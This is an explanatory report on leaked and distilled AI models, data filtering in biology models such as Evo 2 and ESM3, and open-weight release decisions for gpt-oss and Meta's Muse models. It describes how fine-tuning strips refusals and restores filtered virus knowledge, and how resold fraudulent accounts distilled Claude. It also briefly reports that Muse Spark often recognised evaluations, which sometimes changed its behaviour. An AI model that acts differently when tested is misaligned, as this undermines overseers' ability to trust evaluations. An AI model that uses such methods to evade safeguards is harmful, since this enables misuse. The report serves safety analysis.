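Many people ran Stable Diffusion through a free interface by a programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111, and the interface quickly gained features that made it compatible with the stolen model. According to *NovelAI Tutorial* (2022), an anonymous log, by 9 October users had the full model working in this interface and the curated one partly working. They had worked out NovelAI's preset random seed and how it handled brackets in prompts differently, and the interface had a new setting to help match NovelAI's output.

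NovelAI published its technical article on 11 October without mentioning the breach. By then, anyone who wanted the methods could look for them in the stolen code, so NovelAI gave away little by explaining them. About a month later, the developers of Waifu Diffusion, an open anime model, were also training on uncropped pictures. Stability AI cited the article in a later paper, whose references appear in *Latest Advances in Stable Diffusion Technology*.

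Some people accused AUTOMATIC1111 of copying the new hypernetwork feature from the stolen code. The programmer denied it, and users who had read the leaked code replied that NovelAI had included lines from AUTOMATIC1111's program. Neither accusation seems to have reached a court. Short pieces of code that do the same calculation often look alike, so a resemblance would not be strong evidence for either accusation.

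NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, did act against a different project and 23 copies of it, in a takedown notice that GitHub published on 30 November (Anlatan, 2022). The project linked to the leaked files and, according to Anlatan, contained part of NovelAI's server code. Anlatan also said it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before.

### Why nobody could recall the weights

Hobbyists soon mixed the leaked weights into other models. To merge two models, a program takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers, for example 70% of the value in one model and 30% of that in the other. This works when both models descend from the same original, as most anime models then did from Stable Diffusion. It needs no training data and very little computing. If the leaked model supplies the 30%, and someone merges the result into a third model, again at 30%, the leaked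 weights make up 9% of the new model, and nothing in the file indicates where they came from.

The leaked weights very probably spread through merging, but this is hard to prove for any particular model. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who wanted to avoid the stolen weights asked a model's creator whether the model contained them. The creator said it might, but had forgotten which models went into the merge. An anonymous account, githubLEAKnovelai, complained that the published recipe for OrangeMixs, another set of merged models, included the leaked one. Anonymous users have made similar claims about a model called Anything V3, but other users dispute them.

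Takedown notices removed some links. The Hugging Face thread *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* reproduces two complaints that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about online notebooks distributing the files. But every downloaded copy still worked, and anyone who had one could upload it again. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan users who make fake sexual images of real people, found that deletion achieves little. Of the 1,451 explicit models whose links the researchers collected, 98.7% were on a single public site that archives models other sites have removed.

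### Whether the leak caused harm

There seems to be no documented case of harmful images made with the leaked NovelAI weights. This is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it sounds, because people can rarely tell from an image which model produced it, and merging models makes this even harder.

The harm that researchers and reporters have documented involves models that developers released on purpose. In August 2022, the OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* recorded that people were using Stable Diffusion itself to make fake nude pictures of celebrities, and that Reddit had banned several forums for sharing them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* adds that 4chan users reportedly had the model before its release date. In the 2026 study, the small add-on models that people shared were most often based on two later open-weight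 models, SDXL (35.9%) and Flux (29.5%).

Before the leak, someone who wanted fake photographs of a real person could already use a public model, and NovelAI's version was better mainly at drawings. The leak may have increased the number of explicit drawings, but NovelAI was already selling those to subscribers. Its main effect was to reduce NovelAI's head start over competitors.

### LLaMA: a leak without a break-in

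Meta's LLaMA language models leaked five months later. Meta had announced the four models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone uploaded the weights to 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. It was the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public.

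The leaker probably got the files from Meta or from someone Meta had approved. Every approved researcher received a complete copy, so one careless recipient could expose the weights. OpenAI had shared the larger GPT-2 models with four universities under written agreements, with no known leak, but the risk grows with each new recipient.

LLaMA matched or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on standard tests. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, people could readily use it for spam or disinformation, but more specialised misuse would take technical skill. Meta defended its approach as balancing responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, thought Meta had the worst combination, a model still fairly closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks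 it out".

Meserole had a point that law-abiding users wait for an official release after a leak. A company with lawyers will not build a product on stolen weights, and the Hugging Face user who asked about the merge also wanted to avoid them. Criminals don't have that concern, so until the developer officially publishes the model, a leak helps people who misuse it more than it helps law-abiding defenders.

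### Distillation: copying abilities through the front door

NovelAI and Meta each had files leaked. A model can also be copied without a break-in through distillation, which trains a new model on a hosted model's answers. Distillation is slower than stealing the files, and the copy is less complete because the new model learns only from the answers the copier collects.

The 2026 accusations concern distillation without permission, whereas labs such as Meta distill their own models. Anthropic found that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek were used to prompt Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful training material. The accounts were also used to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that its grades could be used to train another model by trial and error. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of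 which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic then accused a much larger company, Alibaba, of distilling Claude to improve its Qwen models. Lawfare reports the figures from Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers about a campaign in the spring, and the website of a radio station, 93.5 The Lloyd, reports the higher figures that Anthropic published in September.

| Accused lab | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
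|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Announced February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three labs together |
| Moonshot | Announced February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Announced February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period and 1.6 million in the second. Either the campaign grew or Anthropic later found more of it. The second row lists fewer accounts, which is puzzling, though that count may cover only the busiest days.

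In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one case of misuse in the report, a distillation case, involved the company's strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class. US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on 8 September. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation.

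DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article instead quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress.

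*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry is right that the method is ordinary, but that does not answer Anthropic's complaint, which was about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs and lobbies for limits on their access to chips, so it benefits if people believe that their progress depends on copying.

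### How much ability distillation transfers

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the best test so far. Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so nobody can withdraw whatever it learned from American models. That month, a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether K3 had learned from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

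Outsiders disagree about how much K3 owes to copying. The head of Arena, a company that ranks AI models, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thought distillation from Claude was clearly involved but was "nothing close to the whole story", because K3's size explained much of its performance.

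K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular tests, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that an independent British test found it far behind them at hacking. The Decoder suggests that this gap could be a sign of distillation. If so, hacking, the ability a lab would most want to withhold, was among those that transferred least. Labs should not rely on this lasting, because by the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, though Ruberry's report doesn't attribute that to distillation.

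### What a lab would have to secure

A lab can withhold weights and code only as long as it protects every copy from intruders, careless partners and its own mistakes. In March 2026, Anthropic released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

A hosted model also needs protection from its own customers, which is harder because each request can look innocent. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests across linked accounts, but the resellers mix these requests with ordinary traffic and replace any account Anthropic bans. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that distillers exploited most. Those checks also affect students, security researchers and small companies,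 while a large lab can pay a reseller to find another way in.

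## Biology models released with data, code or weights left out

NovelAI and Meta lost control of files they had meant to keep. Some developers of biology models try to avoid this by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the published weights never contain the dangerous knowledge. Others publish only a small version of a model and keep the large one on their own servers, or describe the model in a paper without releasing its code.

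Biology models learn from DNA and proteins much as a language model learns from text. DNA is a sequence of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, and a protein is a sequence of amino acids. A trained model may predict whether a mutation will damage a gene, predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. Scientists use these models to look for drugs and explain inherited diseases. Biosecurity experts worry that someone could also use them to make a virus more harmful, although that would still take skilled laboratory work.

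### Evo 2: a DNA model trained without human viruses

Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released the DNA model Evo 2 in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. The institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all* (2025) reports that the team trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, using over 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for several months. The team published the weights, code and training data, which is more than most models described as open provide.

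Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of its training data to try to prevent the public model from being used to design viruses that infect people. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. Researchers used Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested grew and attacked the right bacteria.

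The developers then checked that the ability was missing. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* paper, the model was worse at predicting the DNA of human viruses and the effects of mutations in them. When testers tried to make it write the proteins of dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". The tests were run on the model as Arc published it, but anyone can download the weights and train them further.

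### What outsiders recovered

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect people. Perplexity for DNA is 1 for perfect prediction and 4 for guessing evenly among the four letters. On the viruses used for fine-tuning, the model's median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On 12 viruses it had not seen, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not statistically different from the 3.73 scored by a control version trained on bacteriophages. Fine-tuning therefore improved the model's predictions a lot for the viruses it was trained on and, at most, a little for others.

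Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the Covid virus escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original Evo 2 did no better than guessing and the fine-tuned version scored 0.59. A public tool built for this task scored 0.8, so here the exclusion withheld no ability that wasn't already publicly available. They note that a single fine-tuned model might help with many other tasks that they did not test.

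Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that after training on a virus's close relatives, Evo 2 could predict that virus about as well as harmless DNA. The training took less than an hour on one chip. It helped much less with more distant relatives. In one virus family, perplexity on a group the model had not seen fell by about 20%, and in another it did not fall significantly.

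Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The average correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.16 after fine-tuning, close to that of an older protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The internal calculations of the unmodified Evo 2 already contained some of the information the filter was meant to remove. But Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable misuse.

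Black and colleagues kept their code and their set of viruses private to make the work harder to repeat, which delayed repetition by about four months. In March 2026 an AI engineer with no background in biology repeated the main result in a weekend for about $760, with an AI coding agent doing most of the work. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black add in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the engineer could draw on work published after the original study, and that the improvement on unseen viruses was again not statistically significant. They consider the risk from Evo 2 low even after such training, because other public models do better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse. They worry that a future developer might rely on the same safeguard for a much stronger model.

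The exclusion also makes defensive work harder. A model trained on human viruses could help design vaccines, where speed matters most during a pandemic. Vaccine researchers can fine-tune Evo 2 too, but that takes time and money that a ready-made model would save.

### Filtering a language model's training data

Removing text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data has given better results. The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK government's AI Security Institute, the open-model group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford.

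The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, keeping the design the same but varying the data. One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program searched every document for words associated with dangerous biology and flagged any that contained at least two. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The milder filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

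The researchers tested the models with questions on harmless topics close to bioweapons work, since testing for dangerous knowledge would have meant writing it down. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing should score 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which a model never sees the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

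The researchers compared the filtered models with safeguards that developers add after training, mainly circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. Earlier safeguards of this type had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, where a step is one update of the weights. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, an advantage of more than ten times. Circuit breaking also wore off when the researchers trained a model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which someone might do with no bad intentions, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge that way.

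The protection is modest in absolute terms. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get. The collection they used and its test questions cost their makers over $200,000, and the collection was only a harmless stand-in. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, although the institute was partly judging its own research.

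The most serious limit of filtering is that someone can give the model the missing knowledge as text. The researchers had the AI model Claude write 1,000 questions, each meant to be easy for a non-expert who had read the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself. Circuit breaking stopped models from using supplied text, so it made sense to combine it with filtering. But every model's protection failed when the researchers both trained it further and supplied the text.

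O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the right paper can also read it without the model, so the model may add little. That is reassuring about plain facts, but less so if a stronger model could explain a paper the person doesn't understand or connect it with ten others. The experiment can't show whether one could, because the models were small and the tests covered only facts. The developer of a hosted model could make use of the same weakness by filtering the training data and then supplying the missing text only to users it trusts.

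Filtering also seems to work better for some subjects than others. In their review, Casper and colleagues conclude that its effects last when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they remove a narrow topic, such as the viruses left out of Evo 2's training data. Filtering does little against general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn without precise facts. It is unclear whether filtering works for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

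### ESM3: a small public version and a large hosted one

ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, can propose a new protein from a partial description of its sequence, shape or function. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, but EvolutionaryScale publicly released the weights of only a 1.4-billion-parameter version. Outsiders could apply for hosted access to the larger versions. The company found that larger versions solved harder design problems, so people who had only the small model lacked some abilities altogether.

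EvolutionaryScale also filtered the small version. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also removed harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do. The Decoder reported that experts who tested the open version thought the benefits of releasing it outweighed the risks. Their judgement was about the whole release and doesn't establish that the filtering removed the ability. The two fine-tuning studies used Evo 2, so they don't show how well ESM3's filter would withstand fine-tuning.

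When a developer leaves viruses out of a model's training data, defenders can lose a tool for spotting dangerous variants. The vaccine company BioNTech and its partner InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on proteins from the Covid virus to find worrying new variants. EvolutionaryScale says the two companies flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

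In November 2026, 29 months after announcing ESM3, EvolutionaryScale still listed public weights only for the small version. Training the largest version took more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is expensive for a university group. A rival with that much computing power would probably rather build a new model than copy one from 2024.

The ESM team moved to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, which published the weights of a newer model, ESMC, in May 2026. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* reports 2.37 × 10^23 training operations, less than a quarter of what the largest ESM3 needed. ESMC is built to analyse proteins, not generate them, so it cannot replace ESM3 for every purpose. But Biohub also released ESMFold2, a program based on ESMC that predicts protein shapes and can help design new proteins. Biohub (2026) used it to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and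 immune disease, and 36% to 88% of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. Anyone could therefore download a capable model for that kind of design 23 months after ESM3's announcement.

Biohub assessed the risks before the release, partly by comparing its models with existing open ones. Its website blocks requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins, but these blocks do not apply to copies of the models that people run on their own computers. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* invites researchers who need to make such requests on the website to apply for wider access.

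### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models predict the shape of a protein from its sequence. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind built with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code or the weights. Scientists could use the model on a free website, but only for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. They could not test their own drug molecules, and *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the website blocked certain viral proteins. The ban on viral proteins looks like a safety measure. The limits on drug work look more commercial, because Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs.

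Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the AlphaFold 3 results without the code. In November 2024, six months after the paper, DeepMind published the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics who applied for them. By then Chai-1, an open reproduction, had been available for two months.

| Reproduction | Who built it | Public release | How closely it matched AlphaFold 3 |
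|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | 77% against 76% on a standard test with drug-like molecules |
| Boltz-1 | Three graduate students at MIT | November 2024 | Similar accuracy |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | By January 2025 | Broadly similar in ByteDance's own tests |
| OpenFold3 | A group of universities and companies | October 2025, as a preview | Close for some types of molecule, behind for others |

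The developers ran most of these comparisons themselves, and a model that does well on one type of molecule may do badly on another. Still, a university laboratory had an adequate substitute within about four months. Drug companies, which could not use DeepMind's weights, could use Boltz-1 commercially from November.

The missing code was easy to replace because the paper explained the method in detail and most of the training data was public. Righetti and colleagues say that three students developed Boltz-1 in four months. They also estimate that the previous model, AlphaFold 2, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 chips, so computing power was not much of an obstacle either. The expensive part was the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that scientists measured over several decades at a cost of about $12 billion.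 The students could not have replaced that collection if DeepMind had owned it and kept it private.

Isomorphic Labs has been more secretive about its next model, a private drug-design system. In February 2026 it reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test, in which the drugs and proteins differed greatly from those in the training data. It did not explain the method. Competitors now know that such accuracy is possible, but they lack the kind of detailed description that let others reproduce AlphaFold 3 so quickly. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the improvement came from private data, which would be harder to replace than a clever design.

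### Why some omissions lasted longer

The large ESM3 weights stayed private for 29 months, longer than anything else these developers are known to have withheld. They were expensive to reproduce and never left the company's servers. Another reason may be that few people wanted the model once newer ones appeared, in which case the 29 months overstate how long anyone had to wait.

Leaving out data protected Evo 2 for much less time, even though the developers removed the virus genomes before training, so nobody could have recovered them from the weights. The genomes were public, and Arc had already done the expensive work of teaching the model how DNA works in general. The first studies to restore some of the ability appeared about eight months after the release, but the work itself took far less time. A skilled attacker could have done it secretly within weeks. A casual misuser without the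 training probably could not have done it in 2025, but coding agents are now making it easier.

Leaving data out gives more protection if the data is hard to find elsewhere. Righetti and colleagues therefore want tighter control of new datasets on viruses that could cause pandemics, and they cite a proposal to check the identity and purpose of anyone who requests the most worrying datasets. Such controls would not affect genomes that are already public, and they would slow some vaccine research. They would also require many laboratories to cooperate, and developers of biology models have been slow to adopt voluntary precautions. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biology models for dangerous abilities before release, but developers did so for fewer than 2.5% of the models they released, by one count that Righetti and colleagues cite.

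## Meta's Muse models and OpenAI's gpt-oss: open versions of private systems

EvolutionaryScale published a small version of ESM3 and kept the larger ones on its own servers. OpenAI and Meta later did something similar with general-purpose language models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Meta published those of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Both companies offered stronger models through hosted access at the time. Each tested its open model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

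### OpenAI's worst-case test

gpt-oss consists of two models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had trained them to refuse dangerous requests and had filtered some hazardous biology out of their training data, but it assumed that someone would try to undo this once the weights were public. It therefore tested the model that such a person might end up with, as well as the one it planned to publish.

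Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the OpenAI team trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

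Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with open models from other developers and concluded that it might slightly increase the biological ability available to the public but would not advance it substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

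The test was demanding, because OpenAI's engineers are better at training models than almost anyone who would misuse gpt-oss. Three groups of outside experts also reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. But the test measured what skilled people could do in August 2025, and training methods have improved since then.

### Added risk

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to check it against a fixed limit. Since o3 was below "High", a weaker model should be too. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate its marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

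Suppose a would-be attacker can answer 50 of 100 difficult laboratory questions correctly with the best open model, and 53 with a new model. The added risk comes from the three extra answers. If the new model scored 45, an attacker would have little reason to use it, and withholding it would mainly inconvenience other users.

The reasoning has a weakness when many labs follow it. If the first lab starts from a model that gets 50 questions right, and ten labs in turn each publish a model that gets three more right, the last model gets 80 right, even though each lab can truthfully call its own contribution small. A lab can guard against this by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did, or by measuring from a baseline that doesn't change with each release.

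The answer also depends on what counts as already available. A closed model may be an adequate substitute for someone who can get around its refusals and replace banned accounts, but most casual misusers cannot do this. Two open models with equal scores may pose different risks if one is much easier to run.

### Muse Spark, closed in April

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, under a licence that restricted some uses. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model inside its own products. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, and reported that Meta hoped to open future versions.

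Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model's chemical and biological ability as likely "high risk" before safeguards. Meta had not shown that Spark could help someone make a weapon, but rated it cautiously because its test results were too strong to rule that out. The report rated the risk from hacking as "moderate or lower" because Spark was clearly weaker at hacking than rival models. On one set of hacking challenges, Spark succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

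To reduce the chemical and biological risk to "moderate or lower", Meta trained Spark to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect people who kept making them, and monitored suspicious users over longer periods. The hosted system refused 98.0% of the requests in a biology test and 99.4% in a chemical agents test. The detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model.

Outsiders can also use the report to estimate the added risk, because Meta ran the same bottleneck tests on three unnamed open models. These tests covered the difficult steps that could hold up an attacker.

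| Bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out the work | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

An open model already did slightly better than Spark on the biological questions. If Meta had judged only by added risk, these scores would have given it little reason to withhold Spark over biology, but more reason over chemistry. One set of tests is a narrow basis for that decision, and the six-point gap in biology may be due to chance.

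The test results were also open to some doubt. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had seen before. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities.

PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns*, a machine-written news summary, says that Meta kept the weights private for fear of chemical and biological misuse. The rating makes this plausible, but in its safety report Meta used the rating to justify the safeguards on its hosted service. Meta would have needed those safeguards whether or not it planned to publish the weights.

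### From Glimmer to Spark Open

Meta began to open the Muse family four months later.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Meta's own products |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Also hosted access for outside developers |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Hosted |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Hosted |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Hosted |
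| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights |

Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Spark, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). It can run on a personal computer, and its Apache licence puts almost no conditions on users. The day Meta released Glimmer, it also promised to release the weights of a version of Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. The weights came out more than nine weeks later. In the meantime, Meta launched Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release that model's weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

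Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, meaning they are used to produce any one token. A computer has to store the whole model but does much less arithmetic than the model's size suggests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it.

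Meta also wrote faster routines for running Spark Open and added them to SGLang, a public model-serving program. Individual operations ran up to 3.95 times as fast, but on one AMD chip the whole system sped up by only 3%.

Spark Open differs from the hosted Spark 1.2 mainly in its additional safety training. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta's engineers say this training makes the model harder to misuse when it runs without a hosted model's filters and monitoring. They also say that Spark Open and Spark 1.3 share a base model but differ in later training. Some observers suspected that the extra safety training had damaged Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it more likely that Spark Open was a safety-tuned Spark 1.2, in which case the training had lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point.

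### What Meta did about the biological risk

In its October announcement, Meta said it had evaluated Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model met the thresholds for release under Meta's framework. The announcement did not mention biology or the "high risk" rating from April, or explain what had changed since then. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon.

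There are at least three possible explanations. The extra training may have reduced the risk enough. Meta may have decided that Spark Open added little to what other open models could do. Or Meta may have changed its thresholds. In April it used the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, but in October it cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". An outsider would have to compare the two documents to find out whether the thresholds changed along with the name.

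If Meta relied on the extra training, its value as a safeguard depends on how long it lasts once other people can modify the model. Earlier safeguards like this usually wore off quickly under further training, as O'Brien and colleagues noted. Meta also published software for training Spark Open further, which can help a hospital adapt the model but can equally help someone remove its refusals. Training a model this large takes expensive equipment, so few casual misusers could do it. But, as with PGP's printed code, one group could do the work and share the result with everyone else.

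OpenAI's test on gpt-oss was designed to measure this. In its announcement, Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but did not say whether anyone had tried to train them away. The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends that people who deploy Spark Open add their own safeguards. Legitimate companies may well follow that advice, but it won't stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

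### Why Wonder stayed closed

Three days before releasing Spark Open, Meta launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta offers them through its hosted service and its programming tool, but reserves Wonder Full for subscribers to the tool (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Lambert ranked them behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard tests and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

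Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. "Security" could refer to misuse, foreign rivals or the safety of Meta's own systems. "Performance" is harder to read as a safety reason.

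The explanation is consistent with what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2024, when the company was still promoting open models enthusiastically. He said that it might not be safe to open a model after a significant change in capabilities (Fortune, 2025). Without a definition of "significant", Meta could apply that exception to almost any new model.

### Meta's case for openness

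Zuckerberg argued for wide access in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on the day of Glimmer's release. He wrote that the main danger is that a few companies, governments or experts will control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that individuals with powerful tools can keep institutions, and one another, in check. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, notes that he also presented open source as the fairer way to develop the technology.

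Zuckerberg also made a national argument. In the essay, quoted in Fortune (2026), he opposed limits on foreign open models and called for American ones to be the best in the world. According to Kitson, Wang expects developers in China to use Spark Open and welcomes this. Meta therefore did not intend the open release to exclude China, the country whose labs it most wants to beat.

Critics object to different parts of Meta's approach. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for governments to pause advanced development. On that view, if a model is too powerful to build, opening its weights and keeping them closed are both mistakes. Platformer, a technology newsletter, complained that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question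 of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control the systems.

The balance-of-power argument is reasonable for much of what people do with AI. With a good model, a small firm can compete with a large one, and a journalist can check a government's figures. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because one person could do harm that millions of well-equipped people could not quickly undo. Vaccines take months to make and distribute even once they are designed.

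Hosted access to Wonder also gives people less independence than the essay's argument seems to call for, because Meta can offer a free version to billions of people and still cut any of them off.

### Safety and commercial secrecy

A lab's best model is usually both its most dangerous and its most profitable. A lab that cared only about preventing misuse would keep that model closed and open an older one, and so would a lab that cared only about money. Either could describe its decision as responsible, and the people deciding may not know which reason matters more to them.

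Some of Meta's terms for Spark Open are commercial and do not improve safety. Lambert reports that a company with more than $20 million a month in revenue needs a separate licence to use the model in its products, and that products must display the words "Built with Muse". The licence also includes an acceptable-use policy intended for safety, but Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms.

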